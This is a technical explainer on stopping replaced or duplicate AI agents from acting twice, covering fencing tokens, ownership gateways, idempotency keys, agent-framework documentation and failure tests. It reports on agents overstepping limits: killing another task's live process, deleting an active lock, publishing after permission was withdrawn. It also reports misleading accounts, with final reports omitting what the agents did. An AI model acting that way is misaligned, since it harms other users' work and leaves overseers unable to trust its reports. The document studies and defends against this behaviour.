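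Shorter reservations reduce this risk but can expire before a slow agent uses them. When 16 programs worked on separate tickets, about 96% of attempts finished within a tenth of a second if each program ran as its own process, but almost none did if a single overloaded process handled them all. When all 16 tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded each time, because its change gave the ticket a new version and invalidated the other 15 requests.

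CommitGate typically added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, compared with a simpler program enforcing the same rules. The whole exchange, including issuing and using the reservation, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which hardly matters for an agent that reasons for several seconds.

The check also worked with existing agent software. In one experiment, agents on the coding platform OpenHands fixed a bug and then had to publish the result. The agents read that they had permission to publish to the live version, and Santos-Grueiro then withdrew it. Without the check, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still published to the live version in all 12 runs. With the check, they never published there without permission. In 11 of 12 runs they followed their instructions and published to a test version, for which they had separate permission, and in the other run they stopped.

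Tests with LangChain, a framework for building agents, showed that a single agent can invalidate its own approval without any action by the manager or another agent. All five models put two changes to a ticket in one message, and both changes had been approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid. LangChain made the second change anyway, whereas the protected ticket service refused it.

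### What a refusal can and cannot replace

After a refusal, the task is still unfinished, and the agent needs to learn what went wrong. In the tests with five models, 42 of the changes for each model left a permitted way forward, such as finishing an earlier step or reading the current version. On the protected service, GPT completed the task properly in 30 of these runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. If the service returned the reason for its refusal, the agent could avoid guessing. An earlier notice could also keep it from preparing a useless request.

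The service can also enforce only the conditions that its developers specified. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) simulated changes between approval and action. Checking only at approval let through all 4,403 requests that had become invalid by the time of action. When the check was made at the moment of action and required the request, the authority and the policy all to still match, it rejected all the invalid requests and accepted all 5,899 valid ones. A check on the action alone accepted 61% of the invalid requests, and a check on the authority alone accepted 39%.

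Shu then tried the complete check on 2,560 attacks that other researchers had designed. It let through 25%, mostly because those attacks exploited facts it did not examine, such as where a piece of data came from. These artificial tests do not predict failure rates in a real firm.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that fixed checks before a change helped when tools accepted any well-formed request, but added little when the tools already enforced their own conditions.

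### Agents that displace another task

Even an agent with a valid mandate can do harm by taking a resource from another task that is using it properly. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 such conflicts. In each, a healthy task was already using something that the agent's new task needed, such as disk space, a lock file or a meeting room. The agent could stop the existing task but did not have permission to do so.

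Across 17 models, the agent completed its own task and disabled the existing one in 44.5% of runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to start training a model on a graphics processor that another program was using to serve live requests. It shut down that program, started the training and reported only that training was running. In another run, an agent found a lock file that belonged to an active Git process. It wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", then deleted the file. Locks like the text files in Carlini's compiler project do not protect against an agent that is able and willing to delete them.

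Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs and deliberately interfered with the existing task in 68.5% of those, so failure to notice the conflict does not explain most of the interference. In about a third of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues examined for disclosure, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

Adding one sentence that asked the agent not to affect existing work reduced the rate only to 38.2%. Agents recognised a conflict about as often as before, but they were somewhat less likely to act on their own and more likely to refer the decision to the user.

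Every ClashBench case contains a conflict, so the figures measure how agents respond to conflicts, not how often conflicts occur. The agent also could not ask for approval and wait for an answer, as it might in an office. Results ranged from 25.2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code.

### Recording who owns a resource

*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a gateway against this behaviour. (The database design of the same name by Davis and colleagues is unrelated.) For each resource, the gateway keeps a lease that records which task holds the resource, on whose behalf, and until when. The lease also specifies whether others may share the resource and how to test whether the holder is healthy.

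When an agent requests an action, the gateway identifies the resource it would affect, even if the agent uses a different name for it. It then looks up the resource's holder and checks its health. The gateway blocks any action that would harm a healthy holder unless the agent has a single-use permit to displace that holder. Where possible, it suggests an alternative, such as another port or a smaller share of memory.

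Two small language models each faced 60 conflicts under five arrangements. The table combines their results.

| Arrangement | Healthy holder displaced | New task completed | Both tasks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| Prompt to preserve existing work | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| Ban on certain operations | 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Plain lock | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
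| Ownership checks | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The plain lock did no better than having no guard because it controlled only the order of requests. If a new task tried to shut down a running server, the lock queued the request and then let it through, because it had no record that the server belonged to another task. The lock would have given some protection if the server's own task had held it until that task finished, but it would then have been a record of ownership.

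Banning whole classes of operation protected every holder but also blocked most of the new tasks. The ownership checks avoided this, largely by offering agents alternatives. Agents tried an alternative in 81 runs and completed the task in 73 of them.

The protection failed if a healthy holder missed a renewal, because its lease expired and the gateway let another task displace it while it was still working. A web server that has missed a renewal because of a brief network fault has no reason to stop, unlike the holder of an ordinary lease. Zhu, Yang and colleagues suggest testing the holder's health before treating an expired lease as abandoned. This would protect the server, but a faulty test could still let another task displace it, or keep a resource reserved for a program that had stopped doing useful work.

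An early version of the gateway also accepted a task's name as proof of ownership, so an agent could displace a holder by using the holder's name. The later version checks both the name and who is making the request, and refuses the request if they do not match.

The result of zero is unsurprising because the gateway used fixed rules to refuse actions, and every action in the test passed through it. The size of the improvement is less certain because the models had 0.6 billion and 2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and chose from a short list of actions in synthetic cases. A more capable agent might follow a cautionary prompt more often, but it might also find a way around the gateway.

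Because these rules protect the existing holder, an orchestrator that replaces a refund agent would have to either give the new agent a permit to displace the old one or transfer the lease.

### Why a worker's name is not enough

After a handover, the gateway must identify which process is in charge, and a name alone is not always enough. *DHSched* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a service that runs animated speaking avatars. The workers are programs on graphics processors, not language-model agents, but the service moves sessions between them much as an orchestrator reassigns a mandate.

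1. Worker A runs a session under epoch 1.
2. The service moves the session to worker B under epoch 2, but the old process on A keeps running.
3. The service moves the session back to A under epoch 3, and A starts a new process.
4. The old process on A asks for the next piece of text.

If only the worker's name is checked, the old process passes because A is in charge again, and the text may then go to both the old process and the new one. An epoch check rejects the old process because it still carries epoch 1. An orchestrator could create the same confusion by replacing "refund-agent-1" with "refund-agent-2" and later starting a new agent named "refund-agent-1".

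DHSched stores three items for each session: the current epoch, the worker selected to run it and the worker that has actually taken over. It gives text to worker w carrying epoch e only if

current epoch = e, selected worker = w and active worker = w.

Moving a session raises the epoch and clears the active worker in one step. The old worker loses access immediately, whereas basic fencing would let it keep access until the new worker sent a request.

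Wang and colleagues compared several rules in 100,000 simulated runs each.

| What the service checks | Runs in which two owners received text |
|---|---|
| The assignment only, when it chooses a worker | 99.9% |
| The worker's claim, once, when it takes over | 99.4% |
| The worker's name, before every piece of text | 14.0% |
| The worker's name and epoch, before every piece of text | 0% |

About 55% of the runs returned a session to an earlier worker, and checking only the name failed in 25.5% of those. Multiplying the two gives 14.0% of all runs, so returns account for essentially all of that rule's failures. The simulation deliberately included delayed requests from old workers, so these rates are much higher than they would be in a real service. In a separate test with a real Redis database, checking only the name failed in 20.2% of 10,000 returns, and once again, adding the epoch removed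 every failure.

The epoch also protects against late orders to replace a worker. Suppose an orchestrator detects a failure and queues an order to replace the worker, but another part of the system replaces it first. Carrying out the old order would then remove a healthy worker. DHSched labels each order with the epoch in which the failure occurred and discards it if the epoch has changed. Without this check, late orders restored outdated ownership in 6.8% of simulated runs when a tenth of orders were late, and in 34.9% when half were.

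In production, the service moved 9,927 sessions on 10 June 2026, and its operators observed no case of two owners. This is encouraging, although they could have missed any that occurred.

DHSched controls what a worker receives, not what it sends. This works for an avatar, which has nothing new to say without more text. But a refund agent that already has its instructions can send the $400 without further input, so its gateway would have to check the epoch on outgoing requests.

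## What orchestration frameworks and agent protocols promise

Most firms assign work to agents using an existing framework rather than writing their own software, and sometimes they also use a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together. Official documentation is good evidence of what a product's developers promise and what they leave to the user, but weaker evidence of how the product behaves. Software can fall short of its documentation, as bug reports about several frameworks show, or include safeguards that the documentation doesn't mention.

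### Claude Code's agent teams

Claude Code can run several copies of itself as a team, an experimental feature that users must switch on. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a *lead*, which divides up the work, and *teammates*, which carry it out. They share a list of tasks, each marked pending, in progress or completed. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate can claim the next one itself. A file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task at once.

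The lock controls which agent claims a task, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting without a claim. Anthropic notes that the lead sometimes starts on tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates. A team can also form without a request from the user, because once the feature is on, a helper generally becomes a teammate if the lead names it, and Claude sometimes names helpers on its own.

Anthropic mentions no time limit on a claim. If a teammate fails to mark a task completed, the tasks that depend on it cannot start. The user then has to check whether the work is done, and either correct the status or have the lead prompt the teammate. If a teammate stops after an error, the user can start a replacement.

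That replacement may run at the same time as the original. A teammate that seems to have stopped may be waiting to retry a failed request to the model, and a message from another agent makes it retry immediately. A shutdown request may not stop it in time, because the teammate can refuse, and even if it agrees, it first finishes its current tool call, including the $400 refund if that is the call in progress.

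The nearest thing to a gateway is the permission prompt. Teammates' prompts appear in the lead's session, where a user might notice two requests to send the same refund. But starting the lead with permission checks off turns them off for every teammate too. Plan approval involves no review. When a teammate in planning mode sends its plan to the lead, Claude Code approves it on arrival.

Resuming an earlier session restores the task list but not the teammates that ran inside the lead's program. Anthropic advises telling the lead to start new ones. A new teammate doesn't receive the lead's conversation history, so it could resend an email that its predecessor already sent.

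### Resuming work in Google's ADK and Temporal

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, can log each completed step so that an interrupted workflow can continue. In an example from Google's *Resume stopped agents*, an agent runs tools A and B, then fails while running tool C. When the workflow resumes, ADK restores the results of A and B and runs C again. Google warns that a tool may run more than once and tells developers to add their own protection to tools that make purchases. A LangGraph maintainer has confirmed that LangGraph can also rerun a step on resuming.

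If tool C is the refund and the bank paid before the agent failed, the customer gets a second $400 unless the tool's developer has prevented it. Google suggests that the tool check for duplicates, but a check of past payments would miss a request that is still pending.

To resume a workflow, a program sends ADK the identifier of the interrupted run. Google's guide lists power failures and dropped network connections among the possible causes of an interruption. A power failure stops the original run, but a dropped connection may leave it running. The guide does not cover a resume request for a run that is still active, or two resume requests at once. Khan tested paused workflows and found repeated actions when two resume requests were made at once.

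Temporal is a *durable execution* system, which saves the result of each step so a workflow can survive a crash. Temporal's *Google ADK integration* describes a plug-in that runs every model call and tool call as a separate step. After a crash, Temporal can *replay* the workflow, rerunning its code with the saved results instead of making those calls again.

Replay in Temporal should prevent the failure that Zheng and colleagues produced, in which a restored agent wrote a new reference number and paid again. Temporal has saved the model's original reply, so the reference number stays the same. But if a crash comes after the bank pays and before Temporal saves the result, the payment step may run again, and the bank has to recognise the repeated number to avoid paying twice.

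### Leader election in Kubernetes

Kubernetes has more definite rules for a process that stops responding. A lease record names the current leader. Its *Coordinated Leader Election* explains that several candidates may try to take an expired lease, but only one succeeds, because each update must match the record's current version. By default, a leader that cannot renew its lease gives up after 10 seconds, and other candidates wait 15 seconds before taking over.

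The difference allows for clocks that run at different speeds. According to the library's documentation, the tolerance is roughly the ratio of the two periods, so the defaults allow one clock to run 1.5 times as fast as another. Under the earlier lease formula, this corresponds to an error of 20% in each clock. To tolerate a clock that runs twice as fast, the Kubernetes documentation suggests periods of 60 and 30 seconds.

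The library's developers still warn that it does not guarantee that only one leader acts at a time, a protection they call fencing. The extra five seconds protect against clock error, but not against a leader that pauses after its last check or a request that arrives late.

One optional setting adds a further risk by releasing the lease as soon as the leader begins to shut down, so that a successor need not wait. The developers caution that all work under the lease must finish before the release, or two processes may act at once. For a refund agent, that work would include any payment request still in progress.

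The lease record also counts how many times the leader has changed. A leader could send this count with its requests as a fencing token, but the payment service would have to check it. The count might also stay the same if a process restarts under its old name, and the service then couldn't use it to distinguish the old process from the new one.

The table compares the three systems. "No mention" means the documentation named above does not cover the point, though the feature may still exist.

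| Question | Claude Code agent teams | Google's ADK | Kubernetes leader election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can two agents claim the same task? | A file lock prevents simultaneous claims. | No mention | Only one candidate can take the lease. |
| What happens if the claimant goes silent? | The user or lead prompts or replaces it. | A program can resume the run. | Another candidate takes over after the lease expires. |
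| Does anything refuse a replaced agent's late action? | No mention | No mention | The library does not guarantee it. |
| Who supplies the idempotency key? | No mention | No mention of keys; the tool's developer must prevent duplicates. | No mention |
| Can restoring a session repeat outside actions? | No mention; teammates are lost but tasks remain. | Yes | Does not apply, because the library only elects a leader. |

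### Amazon's guidance on arbitration

AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* advises firms to add an *arbiter*, a separate agent that settles conflicts between the others. The arbiter acts only when another agent requests it. It follows priority rules if agents compete for a resource, compares confidence scores if they have made conflicting decisions, and issues rollback instructions if an action has broken a constraint. Conflicts it cannot settle go to a person.

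This arrangement helps agents that have noticed a conflict, but in the refund example neither agent has any sign of the other, so neither would ask for arbitration. The agents in the canary failure also finished without recognising that anything was wrong. Confidence is a poor guide to authority too, since an agent with the withdrawn $400 instruction may be as confident as its successor with the $150 one. Rollback instructions also cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

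AWS warns against sending every interaction through the arbiter, because it would become a bottleneck. This doesn't rule out a gateway, which applies a quick, fixed check to consequential actions only and doesn't have to weigh disputes as the arbiter does.

AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* ranks agent systems on five levels of maturity. At the fourth level, regular health checks trigger a switch to a fallback agent without waiting for a timeout. Agents can also finish work in progress if the orchestrator briefly fails. Each feature is sensible, but together they can cause a split brain. If the connection between the orchestrator and the refund agent fails, the orchestrator may start the fallback while the original agent completes the refund on its own.

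AWS's separate guidance on repeated actions, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, recommends deriving each idempotency key from the operation's inputs, so that a retry produces the same key. For a refund, those inputs must identify the intended refund, not only the customer and amount.

AWS also recommends *conditional writes* for recovery from checkpoints. These writes change a record only if it still meets a stated condition. If the condition includes the current epoch, the database will reject a late change from an agent that has been replaced.

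AWS's *Appendix A* lists the titles of all 150 practices, and none mentions leases, fencing or leader election, though the full text of a practice may discuss them. A firm using the list as a checklist would find entries on arbitration and idempotency, but nothing reminding it to refuse requests from agents it has replaced.

### Hints and task identifiers

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool can declare that repeating a call is safe, but this is only a hint about the tool and doesn't indicate whether the caller has authority to use it. The hint may be accurate for a tool that sets the refund due on an order, but an agent that has been replaced could still use that tool to change the refund from the corrected $150 back to $400.

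The hint also depends on the tool's developer setting it correctly. A payment tool wrongly marked as safe to retry would still pay twice if called twice, and an agent that trusted the hint might retry more readily.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different developers exchange messages and tasks, gives each task an identifier that agents can use to refer to it in later messages. The identifier does not establish which agent may act on the task, because an old agent and its replacement can both quote it.

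A task identifier may not reveal a duplicate request. If two agents separately ask a supplier's agent to ship the same replacement parcel, the supplier may create two tasks with two valid identifiers. To give one agent exclusive authority, the supplier would have to record which agent currently holds the job and refuse requests from any other.

### Payment mandates

Google's open Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further by attaching signed proof of the user's authorisation, called a mandate, to each purchase. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate* covers how it may pay.

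AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the procedure for a purchase that an agent makes while the user is away.

1. The user approves *open* mandates, which set limits such as the permitted products, merchants and maximum price. They also contain the agent's public key.
2. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs it.
3. The agent signs *closed* mandates for that exact order with its private key.
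4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the order against the checkout mandates and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order. The processor and the merchant then issue signed receipts.

An agent cannot use a stolen copy of the open mandates without the matching private key, but a backup or restored copy of the original agent may have that key. The specification does not cover the transfer of mandates between agents, so an orchestrator that replaces a shopping agent must either give the new agent the old one's key or ask the user to approve new mandates. If the user approves new mandates, the old ones could remain usable until they expire. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that the task allows, and its sample mandates last an hour.

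Two agents with the same key and open mandates could both spend. In AP2's sample data, the user authorises one pair of sneakers for up to $200, and the pair costs $199. If each agent places its own order, each order satisfies these limits, and the user pays $398. The payment parties cannot recognise the second payment as a duplicate by its transaction identifier, because AP2 derives that identifier from the merchant's signed order and the two orders differ.

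AP2 requires the shopping agent not to use an open mandate again until it receives a receipt rejecting its previous attempt. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds that the credential provider, the payment network or the payment processor may reject overlapping mandates, but none of them has to. AP2 does not list the merchant among the parties that may do so.

This is a surprising choice for a protocol that treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 reduces the risk by requiring that receipts be protected so the language model cannot alter them. It also suggests that ordinary program code check each closed mandate before signing it. If both copies of the agent must share one signing service and one store of receipts, that service can refuse the second order. But if each copy has its own key file and receipts, both can place the order without breaking the rule, and the user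 pays twice.

A checkpoint restore could defeat the rule even with a single agent. After a successful purchase, the agent narrows or retires the open mandate in its own records. If a checkpoint from before the purchase includes those records, restoring it brings the used mandate back.

The rule also reduces liveness. If a rejection receipt is lost, the agent cannot retry under the same mandate, even though no payment went through.

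For recurring purchases, a payment mandate can include a total budget. Whoever checks the mandate must add each new payment to the earlier ones and refuse it if the total would exceed the budget. This prevents overspending only if both agents' payments count towards the same running total, and AP2 does not specify who keeps that total. Even if the total is kept correctly, a $1,000 budget would not stop two agents from each buying the same $199 sneakers.

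## How an orchestrator can give one agent exclusive authority

A firm can use ordinary components to build the protection that these frameworks and protocols leave out. A database records which agent is in charge, a gateway refuses requests from any other agent, and idempotency keys keep requests that have already left the gateway from being carried out twice.

### The mandate record

The orchestrator keeps one record for each mandate in a database whose contents survive a crash. The refund's record might look like this just after the first agent starts.

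| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Refund for order 1182, version 1 of the instructions, open |
| Limits | One refund of at most $400, to the card the customer paid with |
| Current holder | Process 5531, running refund-agent-1 |
| Fencing token | 7 |
| Lease expiry | 60 seconds after the claim |
| Intended effects | "First refund for order 1182": $400, key K-1182-1, planned |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives separate identifiers to the work, each attempt at it, the current period of authority (identified by a token) and each outside effect. A retry by the same worker is a new attempt under the same token, whereas giving the work to another worker raises the token. The effect keeps its identifier in both cases. An agent restored from a checkpoint should count as a new holder of authority, because the original process may still be running.

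The database becomes a single point of failure, because no agent can claim a mandate or issue a refund if it stops. This risk is acceptable in this design because a late refund does less harm than a double one, and a firm can shorten outages by keeping copies of the database on several servers. According to the book, one durable database is enough for a modest number of agents.

A database that returns to an earlier state is a greater danger. If a backup copy takes over without the latest changes, the token could fall from 8 to 7, which would put the replaced agent back in charge. A claim should therefore count only once a majority of the servers have stored it. After restoring an old backup, the firm should raise every token above any it may have issued and treat recent actions as unsettled.

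Alarms should not depend on the same database as the work they monitor. In one of the book's cases, a failed read blocked a whole unit of work, and the program meant to detect such problems raised no alarm because it read from the same blocked store.

### Claiming the mandate

An agent takes over an expired mandate with a single conditional update:

```
UPDATE mandates
SET holder = 'process 5602', token = 8,
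    lease_expires = now() + 60 seconds
WHERE id = 'refund-1182' AND status = 'open'
  AND token = 7 AND lease_expires < now()
```

The database checks the conditions and makes the change in one indivisible step. If two agents try at once, one raises the token to 8, and the other's update fails because the token is no longer 7. Only the database's clock matters, so errors in the agents' clocks don't produce two holders.

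The lease lets the orchestrator replace a silent agent, but it does not guarantee that the agent has stopped. Authority therefore has to be checked where the action takes effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that checking it when the orchestrator hands out work is not enough, because a failure makes the orchestrator's information about which workers are alive unreliable.

Marcus, a system that runs coding agents in parallel, uses leases without such a check. According to Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System*, an agent that has not yet reported progress has 80 seconds before the system may give its task to another agent. To avoid replacing slow agents, Marcus also compares each silence with that agent's usual interval between reports. If it still replaces a working agent, that agent's next progress report recreates its lease. But in the documentation's example, another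 agent claims the task five seconds after the system releases it, so both could be working on it. This is tolerable for code because each agent works on its own branch, but two agents issuing refunds would need a gateway between them and the bank.

### The gateway

The agents must not hold the payment provider's password. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a design for controlling agents in which the model can only propose an action, and separate software, which holds the credentials, carries it out.

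1. The agent asks the gateway to carry out "first refund for order 1182" and presents its token.
2. In one database transaction, the gateway verifies which process is asking, checks that its token is current and the request is within the limits, and changes the refund from "planned" to "sending".
3. The gateway sends the payment request to the provider with the stored key.
4. When the reply arrives, the gateway saves the receipt and marks the refund "done".

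Step 2 has to check the token and reserve the refund in a single transaction, because otherwise a takeover could happen between the two. Since a reservation and a takeover both use the same record, the database puts one before the other. A pause or a badly chosen lease can therefore delay the refund, but it can't cause the gateway to accept an outdated request.

If requests wait in a queue inside the gateway, the gateway can first mark the refund "reserved" and change the mark to "sending" only when the request leaves. Zhu and Wang recheck the token at that moment. A takeover can then release any refund still marked "reserved", because the gateway has not sent it and will not send it later.

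An action that takes effect inside the firm's own database is simpler to handle. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) puts the action and its unique identifier in the same transaction. A simultaneous duplicate waits for that transaction to finish. If the transaction succeeds, the duplicate gets the saved receipt, and if it fails, the duplicate can try again. A payment provider runs its own database, so the gateway cannot include the payment in its transaction.

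The gateway protects only the actions that pass through it. EffectFence, an open-source library that keeps a similar record of actions, has the same documented limitation. In its demonstration, 1,000 attempts to make the same charge resulted in only one charge, but an agent with its own route to the payment provider could still charge the card again. EffectFence keeps its records in memory and loses them when it restarts.

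The firm therefore has to close the other routes. It should cancel passwords that agents or their tools already have, configure the provider's account to accept requests only from the gateway, and compare the bank statement with the gateway's records to find payments that bypassed it. The bookkeeper with two payment tools would have to connect both to the same gateway or withdraw one tool's access.

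Mislabelled tools can also let unsafe operations through. When Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) marked tools that change something as read-only in tests for *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, 9,302 of 9,584 unsafe cases got through. The gateway should refuse any operation it cannot identify, as the ownership gateway of Zhu, Yang and colleagues does.

The checks also slow actions down somewhat, though estimates vary widely. CapLease, the system in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, took 0.92 milliseconds on average to reserve and complete an action. Xu found a much larger slowdown in software that also sealed its evidence against tampering. That software handled about 42 actions a second on a Linux machine, compared with 319 for a version without safeguards. For most firms, 42 refunds a second would be enough, and reading and drafting don't have to go through the gateway.

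### One key for each intended effect

The orchestrator writes the intended refund and its key into the record before any agent can act. If an agent finds that the task needs another effect, it proposes one, and the gateway adds it only if the limits allow it. Every later holder must use the existing entries.

Single-use permissions are not a substitute for exclusive authority. Suppose an agent uses such a permission to transfer $500, and the reply gets lost. The agent asks for permission again, and a system that tracks only used permissions gives it a new one. Xu, Fan and colleagues tested how often agents make such requests, using three model families and 282 high-risk actions. After an unclear result, the agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 24% after a handover or restart.

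CapLease prevented the repeats by storing how many times the user had approved the action and deriving a fixed key from that record. A version that kept the same record but sent agents only a reference to it, with no signed permission, worked equally well, so the protection came from the record. It also held when the researchers stopped and restarted processes in 12,000 different sequences, but duplicates returned when they removed the receiving service's ability to recognise repeated keys.

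### Taking over from a silent agent

The order of steps matters in a takeover.

1. The orchestrator waits for the lease to expire and raises the token with the conditional update. From then on, the gateway accepts nothing new from the old agent.
2. A recovery program settles every effect that the gateway may already have sent.
3. The new agent reads the current instructions and the settled results, and makes its own plan.
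4. Only then does it act.

Raising the token first keeps the old agent from sending a payment just after the recovery program has checked for one. A fixed program should do this work because a language model may choose the wrong key or mistake a missing reply for a failure.

| Status in the record | What it means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The gateway has sent nothing. | The new agent may request the refund, and the gateway uses the stored key. |
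| Sending | The provider may or may not have paid. | The recovery program queries the provider or resends with the same key. |
| Done | The gateway has a receipt. | Nobody sends the refund again. |

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, makes similar distinctions and never counts a timeout or a dead process as evidence that an action didn't happen. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' agents, never returns used authority automatically and requires protection against late effects before anyone grants new authority. EffectFence blocks an action that has reported failure until someone investigates, but it is less strict about crashes. If an agent crashes, its claim on the action lapses after a set time so that the action does not get stuck. This could allow a second payment if the first was still being processed.

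The new agent can read the order and draft an email while the payment is unsettled, but it shouldn't send an email saying the refund has gone through.

### The $400 refund with tokens 7 and 8

Suppose the old agent claims the refund mandate at 0 seconds, receives token 7 and a 60-second lease, and never renews the lease. At 62 seconds the orchestrator gives the mandate and token 8 to a new agent. The outcome depends on when the old agent's request reaches the gateway.

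| Arrival at the gateway | What happens to the request | What the new agent finds | What prevents a wrong or second refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds, before takeover | The gateway accepts token 7, and the provider pays and replies at 51 seconds. | "Done", with a receipt | The record of intended effects |
| 75 seconds, after takeover | The gateway refuses token 7 because the record shows 8. | "Planned" | The fencing token |
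| 59 seconds, still in flight at takeover | The gateway accepts token 7 and forwards the request, but the provider has not replied by 62 seconds. | "Sending" | The idempotency key |

A request at 61 seconds would arrive after the lease expired but before the takeover. The gateway can safely accept it, because no other agent is in charge yet and the new agent will find the request in the record. A principal who wants the expiry time to be a firm limit can have the gateway refuse such requests.

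In the 75-second case, the gateway refuses the old request even if the new agent has not sent anything yet, which basic fencing would not do. If both agents had the same instructions, the record of effects would usually have prevented a second refund even without the token. The token is essential when their instructions differ, for example if the new agent has decided to send a replacement parcel or the firm has lowered the refund to $150.

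Raising the token has no effect in the 59-second case, because the first request has already been sent and the provider has no record of tokens. The recovery program resends the $400 refund request with the same key, K-1182-1, so the provider pays only once, whichever request arrives first.

If the firm has lowered the refund to $150 in the meantime, resending the $400 request would carry out a withdrawn instruction. The gateway should send the $150 request under the same key, because a new key could let both payments through. A provider that handles each key only once and rejects changed details will carry out whichever request arrives first and reject the other. If the provider rejects the $150 request, a lookup shows whether the $400 payment succeeded, and the principal can then decide whether to ask the customer for $250 back.

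Some services return the earlier result without comparing the two requests, so the gateway must also check the amount on the receipt. Keys also expire; *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' tools, sets a default of 24 hours. If the takeover happens after the key expires, the gateway must treat the provider as if it accepted no keys.

### If the provider accepts no keys

The record and the token still work without keys, so a completed refund or a late request from the old agent causes no harm. Only a request already in flight is still a problem.

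If the provider publishes a maximum delay, the recovery program can wait that long and then check the provider's list of payments. Suppose the provider finishes every request within five minutes and the list can lag by up to two more. The gateway sent the refund 59 seconds after the start, so the list is conclusive at 479 seconds, just under eight minutes. The gateway has a record of the sending time, which a replacement agent acting alone would not have.

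If the maximum delay is unknown, an empty list of payments does not rule out an earlier request taking effect later, so the refund should stay marked "sending" until someone gets an answer from the provider. Mansoor and colleagues note that checking before a retry leaves a short period in which simultaneous attempts can still produce a duplicate. The gateway removes part of this risk by sending only one attempt at a time, but it cannot stop an old request from taking effect late.

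The firm could also resend and accept an occasional double payment. This might be reasonable for a $4 refund if investigating each case costs more than that, but the principal should decide that in advance instead of leaving it to an agent whose goal is to finish its task.

### Completion, revocation and escalation

The orchestrator closes the mandate only when the record contains a receipt for every required effect, even if an agent has already reported that it finished. The gateway then refuses further requests under any token. The orchestrator has to keep the record as long as any process or saved copy might try the refund again. Otherwise, a restored agent could have the same refund approved as new.

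To revoke the mandate, the principal changes its status to "revoked" and raises the token in one transaction. CapLease also puts revocations and reservations through the same record, so one always comes first. If the revocation is first, the payment cannot start. If the reservation is first, the payment may go through. To avoid misleading the principal, the orchestrator should then report both that the mandate has ended and that the payment's outcome is still unknown.

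When recovery cannot determine an action's outcome, a person has to decide. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a request for help name the outcome at stake, ask a question the person can answer in one line, list the options with a recommendation, and explain why the software can't decide. For the refund, the orchestrator might ask, "Has the provider paid the $400 refund for order 1182?" It would add that the provider has not answered for 20 minutes and does not detect repeated requests, and recommend calling the provider before paying again.

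The mandate stays blocked while the question is open, but unrelated refunds can continue. The principal's answer should carry the token that was current when the orchestrator asked, so that the gateway can reject the answer as outdated if another takeover has happened since.

A stopped workflow can be the right result. The book describes a test that killed a program after it requested a merge from a code-hosting service. A version with a simple retry requested the merge again and reported success. A guarded version sent only one request, alerted a person and marked the workflow as failed. This was a single trial, but it shows why a firm shouldn't judge recovery only by how many tasks succeed.

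### Failure tests

A firm can test the design against a simulated payment provider that keeps its own ledger, so the result does not depend on the gateway's records. The book recommends stopping the software at five points around each outside effect. If the provider accepts keys, these are the correct results for the refund.

| Where the test stops the gateway | Correct result after recovery |
|---|---|
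| Before it sends the request | The provider pays once, after recovery. |
| After sending, before the provider pays | The provider pays once, even if both the original and a repeat arrive. |
| After payment, before the reply arrives | A repeat returns the original result. |
| After the reply arrives, before the gateway saves it | A repeat returns the original result. |
| After the gateway saves the receipt | The gateway sends nothing. |

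The test should stop the program at a named step, because stopping it after a set number of seconds might miss the short interval of interest. It should also include a deliberately naive version of the program that restarts without checking whether it has already paid. If that version never pays twice when the test stops it after payment, the test is faulty. One successful restart is weak evidence, because problems such as growing queues may appear only after several failures.

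Killing processes is not enough, since the most dangerous takeovers begin with a healthy agent that the orchestrator believes is dead. The book therefore recommends disturbing the orchestrator's view of events, a method that the testing tool Sieve used to find bugs in Kubernetes controllers. The tester gives the orchestrator outdated information or hides a change from it, and compares the result with an undisturbed run. For example, the tester could:

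- hide the old agent's renewals so that the orchestrator replaces it while it is working
- deliver its payment request or its report of success after the new agent has taken over
- restart the orchestrator between raising the token and settling the old refund.

In each case, the provider's ledger should show one refund for the right amount, and the gateway's log should show that it refused every new request from the old agent. These tests can reveal errors in the firm's own software, but not whether the real provider honours its keys or whether any agent has another password.

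### When another arrangement is better

Better models would still need the gateway's check, because they can lack information about who holds authority and which requests went through. A paused agent has no way to tell that it lost its authority while it was paused, and a replacement cannot tell from an empty payment list whether a request is lost or late. Newer models do behave better in some situations. They reached truces more often in Anthropic's experiment, and in Santos-Grueiro's tests, three of the five models almost never acted without authority once they received a notice of what had changed. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead. Better models may still reduce how often the gateway has to refuse a request.

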